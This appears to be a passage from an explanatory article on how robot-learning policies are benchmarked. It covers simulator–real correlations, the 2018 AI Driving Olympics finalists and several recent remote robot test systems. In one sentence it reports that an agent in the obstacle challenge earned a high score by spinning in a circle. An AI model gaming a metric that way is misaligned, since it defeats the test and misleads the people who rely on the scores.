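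The results fit that rule. For a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and then had to handle other objects, the correlation was 0.72 and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For a generalist policy it was 0.59, and the saving was over 20%. Badithela and colleagues then left out the hardest of the four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared, with the same robot, policy and simulator. Apparently the simulator had predicted that one position was harder than the others, and little else. (These correlations compare results for individual objects and positions with a single policy. They are naturally lower than the 0.9 for PolaRiS, which compares the average scores of different policies.)

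A simulator can also help to plan the real tests. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated scores to guess which policies will be easy to tell apart, and schedules the real trials accordingly. Only the real trials decide the ranking, and the chance of any mistake in it stays below a chosen limit, usually 10%. A bad simulator can therefore waste trials but can't raise the risk of error above the limit. A good simulator reduced the number of real trials only slightly, from 204 to 195 on a towel-folding task where simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.89.

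In the same experiments, a video simulator appeared to predict the real scores of seven RoboArena policies well, but the high correlation depended on one policy. Its average progress was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 to 0.46 for the others. Without that policy, the correlation fell to 0.05. The simulator could identify the one very bad policy, as a few real runs would also have done, but it was no use for choosing among the other six. Even thousands of real trials left three of those six statistically tied, so no simulator could be validated on the order of those three.

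This evidence weakens the case for running every version of a policy on a real robot. A simulator like PolaRiS can weed out poor versions during development, as Jain and colleagues recommend. They say it does not entirely replace real evaluation, partly because simulators still handle soft objects and complicated contact badly. Real trials are also needed to compare good policies that perform similarly. Simulated results must be checked against new real ones for each new simulator, task or type of policy, so better simulation makes a shared supply of reliable real-world measurements more useful.

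## Does a good benchmark score show that a robot will cope with new conditions?

The first AI Driving Olympics provided early evidence, because its organizers picked the finalists in simulation and then ran their code on real robots. In late 2018, about 110 people made around 2,000 submissions, most for plain lane following. The best five went to a live final that December at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference in Montreal. Zilly, Tani and colleagues (2019) describe the contest in *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018*. Paull is the last of its 17 authors.

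### Five finalists on a real road

The organizers had meant to use an automated laboratory, but it wasn't ready, so they ran the agents by hand. Each agent started from five positions in the town, and a judge recorded how long it stayed on the road and how many tiles it crossed. This table lists the finalists by their performance in simulation, best first:

| Finalist | Method | Tiles in each run | Total |
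| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei Gao | Builds a bird's-eye map of the lane and steers along it | 1, 1, 1, 12, 3 | 18 tiles, 37 s |
| SAIC Moscow | A neural network estimates the heading error and a simple rule corrects it | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 tiles, 15 s |
| JetBrains | A neural network turns images directly into speed and steering | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 tiles, 29 s |
| Jon Plante | Finds the lines by colour and looks up a preset command | 2, 0, 3, 1, 3 | 9 tiles, 34 s |
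| Vincent Mai | Duckietown's standard lane follower with new settings | 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 | 6 tiles, 23 s |

(The paper lists Mai's total as 9 tiles, but the five runs add up to 6.) SAIC Moscow and JetBrains trained their networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward.

The robot covered three tiles or fewer in 24 of the 25 runs, and Gao won because of the one exception. The competition's written rules defined distance as the median of five runs, and by that measure Plante would have won, with two tiles against one for everybody else. Three of the ten pairs of finalists finished in the opposite order from the simulation, and each time a reinforcement learning team lost to an engineered agent. But the differences were a few tiles, so this is weak evidence against learning.

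Mai, who had a Duckiebot to practise on, reported that the lighting at the final caused errors in lane detection. Mai had also raised the motor gains to make the robot faster, and the new values did not suit the competition robot. Control settings that worked best in simulation also did badly on a real robot. SAIC Moscow had randomized the simulator's appearance during training so that the network would not depend on its details, but this was not enough.

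Zilly and colleagues think the lighting and the crowd in the background probably explain most of the short runs, but they did not test either explanation. The agents also ran on a separate computer that received the camera images over Wi-Fi, so delays may have contributed.

The organizers criticized their own contest. Duckietown's lane follower had worked on real robots since 2016 but did poorly in the simulator, and the programs that did well in the simulator failed on the robots. The simulated ranking used 20 runs on a single map, which the organizers said was too little for statistical significance. The first version of the distance score measured speed instead of progress along the lane. One agent in the obstacle challenge got a high score by spinning in a circle. Competitors also had too few chances to test on hardware, and the rules changed too often and too late.

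### Paull on overfitting

By 2022, more competitors were using neural networks for the whole task. Paull told Robohub it remained to be seen which approach was better. Paull expected a well-engineered solution with very little learning to be hard to beat in an environment as well specified as Duckietown. That makes sense, since an engineer who knows the colour and position of the tape can write both into the program. Paull expected learned agents to have the advantage when conditions vary, but gave no results to support this. Paull also doubted that a prize for the fastest robot was the best way to measure that advantage.

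The interviewer asked about agents that fit one course too closely. Paull called such overfitting "the central challenge in building robot competitions", because it is very hard to design a competition that nobody can win that way.

The organizers already took the final score from a hidden test set, though competitors could see their results on a validation set. A hidden street plan exposes an agent that has memorized the turns of the public one, but it is much less effective at exposing an agent that depends on the specification, because the hidden road has the same tape and tiles. According to Zilly and colleagues, Duckiebots can drive in a town of any layout that meets the specification, so a new layout is a fairly mild test.

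Paull's other remedy was a sequence of increasingly difficult levels, each with a pass mark. He wanted to reward general-purpose agents that did reasonably well in many environments. A pass mark also gives developers less reason to tune an agent for a little more speed on one track. Paull planned the levels for that year's competition, but no edition after 2021 is on record, so they were probably never used in competition.

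Paull also worked on how to train agents that generalize. *Generalization Games for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper he co-wrote with Diaz, Gauthier and others, treats training as a game between the agent and "nature", a second player that determines how the environment behaves and where the agent starts. A third player, the principal, can change the rewards of both. The paper describes many existing methods that vary the training conditions or rewards as special cases of this game. In a preliminary experiment, a simplified version matched and sometimes beat leading methods in new environments, with almost a hundredth of the training samples. The theory addresses how to choose training conditions, but not which conditions a fair test should include.

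### Comparable scores, narrow conditions

Standardization makes scores comparable by keeping the conditions the same, so the scores apply only to those conditions. More runs don't solve this. Suppose that agent A succeeds more often than agent B on average, but that its advantage varies between conditions with a standard deviation *s*. Testers choose *m* conditions at random and run each agent *n* times in each. If a single run has a standard deviation *r*, the variance of the measured advantage is roughly

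*s*²/*m* + 2*r*²/(*mn*)

If success rates are near 50%, *r* is 50 percentage points. If *s* is 20 points, the standard error is about 21 points with 100 runs per agent in one set of conditions, and about 7 with one run per agent in each of 100 conditions. Both tests use the same amount of robot time, apart from the work of changing the scene. Extra runs on one map reduce only the second term, and the tester cannot estimate the first from them.

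Tani and colleagues proposed averaging scores over a sample of robots and copies of Duckietown. This partly addresses the problem, because it accounts for differences in motors, wheels and lamps. But every copy of Duckietown follows the same specification, so the average estimates how an agent would do on another Duckiebot in another Duckietown. It is little help in predicting how the agent would do on a road with faded paint. Varying the map and the traffic as well would widen the test, but only within the town's rules.

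### Letting each laboratory choose the task

The problem is worse for generalist policies, which cover a much wider range of tasks and rooms. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) therefore use no fixed tasks or scenes in *RoboArena*. Their system uses a common type of robot, an arm with a gripper and cameras on a movable table, at seven universities.

An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and doesn't know which they are. The evaluator arranges any scene, types any instruction and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. Each policy gets a progress score from 0 to 100, and the evaluator says which did better and why. The conditions have to match only within a pair, for the same reason that two lane keepers are best compared on the same Duckiebot. Differences between laboratories are an advantage here, whereas the Autolab's designers tried to make laboratories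 alike.

To combine the results, the ranking method has to allow for the difficulty of the tasks. It assumes a few hidden types of task and estimates *q*, the chance that a given policy solves a task of a given type. The probability that A wins is then

P(A beats B) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *ν*<sub>*t*</sub> *q*<sub>A,*t*</sub> (1 − *q*<sub>B,*t*</sub>)

where *ν*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of tasks of type *t*. In other words, A wins when it solves the task and B does not. If A solves 99% of the tasks of an easy type and B solves 95%, A wins only about 5% of those comparisons and most of the rest are ties. If they solve 70% and 40% of a harder type, A wins 42% and B wins 12%. The harder tasks therefore provide much more information about which policy is better. The algorithm works out the types from the results, so nobody has to label them.

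Atreya and colleagues collected 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. After each one, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, and all 4,284 runs together provided a reference ranking. The paired comparisons matched this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did. About 100 comparisons, or 200 runs, were enough for a good ranking.

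However, the reference favours RoboArena because it comes from the same tasks and scenes as RoboArena's comparisons. The experiment shows that a test on 17 tasks can rank policies differently from a test on hundreds, but not that those hundreds represent homes or factories. Evaluators chose what to test, and presumably often chose objects already in the laboratory.

Free choice also makes it hard to find out why a policy failed. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design is poorly suited to changing one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, and recommend smaller controlled tests alongside it. They also warn that developers may optimize for the ranking, as has happened with crowd-sourced tests of language models.

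### Automated tests in fixed scenes

Other groups have kept the fixed scene and tried to make the test less laborious or more exact. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) automated the two jobs that take most of an evaluator's time, scoring runs and resetting the scene. They trained a vision-language model on about 1,000 images to score runs by answering questions such as whether the drawer is open. They trained a second policy on about 100 demonstrations to put things back. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

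The automated tests covered six policies on five tasks, including opening a drawer, moving a plastic eggplant and folding a cloth, with 50 runs for each policy and task. The success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from tests run by people. In one 24-hour trial, the system completed about 850 runs, and a person had to step in three times. This level of automation would have solved one of the Autolab's problems, which was that an operator still had to reset experiments.

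Zhou and colleagues also evaluated one policy nine times in a row, with 50 runs each time. The scores were stable for about eight hours and then fell, apparently because the motors had overheated. The system now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours. The Autolab's designers had also planned to rerun an old agent to catch hardware changes.

AutoEval keeps the lighting constant and can't yet vary it, the camera angle or the table surface in a controlled way. The policies weren't trained on its exact scenes, but they were trained on similar ones. A high score is therefore good evidence that a policy can handle the tested drawer under the same lighting, but much weaker evidence that it would cope in other kitchens.

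*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) standardizes even more. Its remote test station fixes the positions of the robot arms, cameras and lights. Before each run, an operator lines up the objects with a transparent image of the required layout. Afterward, three people who don't know which policy they are watching score the result. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes another online service for testing policies on real robots.

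The tasks in RoboDojo are hard. Ten policies each had 180 runs, ten on each of 18 tasks. As of July 2026, the best policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, succeeded in 12.8% of its runs and the second best in 7.2%, while people operating the robots by remote control succeeded every time. If the runs are independent, the 5.6-point gap between the two policies has a standard error of about 3 points, so the success rates alone barely separate them. Their partial-credit scores, 22.9 and 12.0 out of 100, are further apart. The test covers three types of robot, but each has its own six tasks, so the effect of the robot can't be separated from the effect of the tasks.

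RoboDojo's simulated tests bear most directly on new conditions. For 12 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 30 policies in a standard scene and again with random changes to the background, lighting, clutter and objects. The policies had learned the tasks in the standard scene, with a small amount of extra data from varied ones. Here are the three that did best in the standard scene:

| Policy | Standard score | Score with random changes | Drop |
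| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 | 93% |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 | 67% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 20.92 | 5.82 | 72% |

The policy with the best standard score came seventh after the changes. The standard score was accurate, but it would have been a poor basis for choosing a policy to use in varied rooms. People operating the simulated robots completed about 88% of these tasks, so the random scenes did not make the tasks impossible.

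Scores also carried over only moderately to other tasks. RoboDojo's simulated and real tasks are different by design, and the developers trained the policies separately for each set. For the ten policies tested on both, the rank correlation between the published simulated and real scores is about 0.58. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth of the ten in simulation and second on the real robots.

### What is left of the Autolab's approach

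AutoEval and RoboDojo follow the Autolab in offering remote access to a standard physical setup, while RoboArena departs from it on purpose:

| System | What stays the same | Who resets and scores | Published real-robot test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autolab | Town specification and robot design | An operator resets, cameras and software score | 1 agent in 2 laboratories |
| RoboArena | Robot type, and the scene within each pair | The evaluator does both | 7 policies, 4,284 runs |
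| AutoEval | Robot, scene, lighting and task | Trained models do both | 6 policies, 1,500 runs |
| RoboDojo | Robot, layout, cameras and lighting | An operator resets, three people score | 10 policies, 1,800 runs |

DUCKIENet keeps a copy of each agent, but in two newer systems, RoboArena and AutoEval, developers keep the policy on their own server and the robot contacts it over the internet. This suits very large models and companies that want to keep theirs private, but a later test then depends on the developer still having the same version online. RoboDojo, also newer, allows private testing in the same way, but developers who want a verified place on its leaderboard must release the trained policy and the code. RoboDojo also uses hidden layouts, the remedy Paull described, though only to check the public results.

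Paull is not an author of any of these three papers. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2017 Duckietown paper as an example of standardized hardware, so they knew of the platform, but the citation doesn't show that they took their design from it. *RoboArena* cites the Robotarium but no Duckietown paper. *RoboArena* co-author Glen Berseth of the Université de Montréal also worked with Paull on *Generalization Games for Reinforcement Learning*.

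All the policies in these tests are learned, so the tests don't compare learned agents with engineered ones, a contest that was still open when Paull discussed it in 2022. A generalist policy can attempt a task that an evaluator has just typed, in a room it was not trained in, and nobody enters a hand-written program in such a test. Learning has therefore provided much of the flexibility that Paull hoped for, but the RoboDojo results show how unreliable it still was in mid-2026. Paull's point about engineering may still hold for a fixed and well-specified task. Zhou and colleagues found that a scripted routine could reset the scene without a learned policy for some of their more structured tasks.
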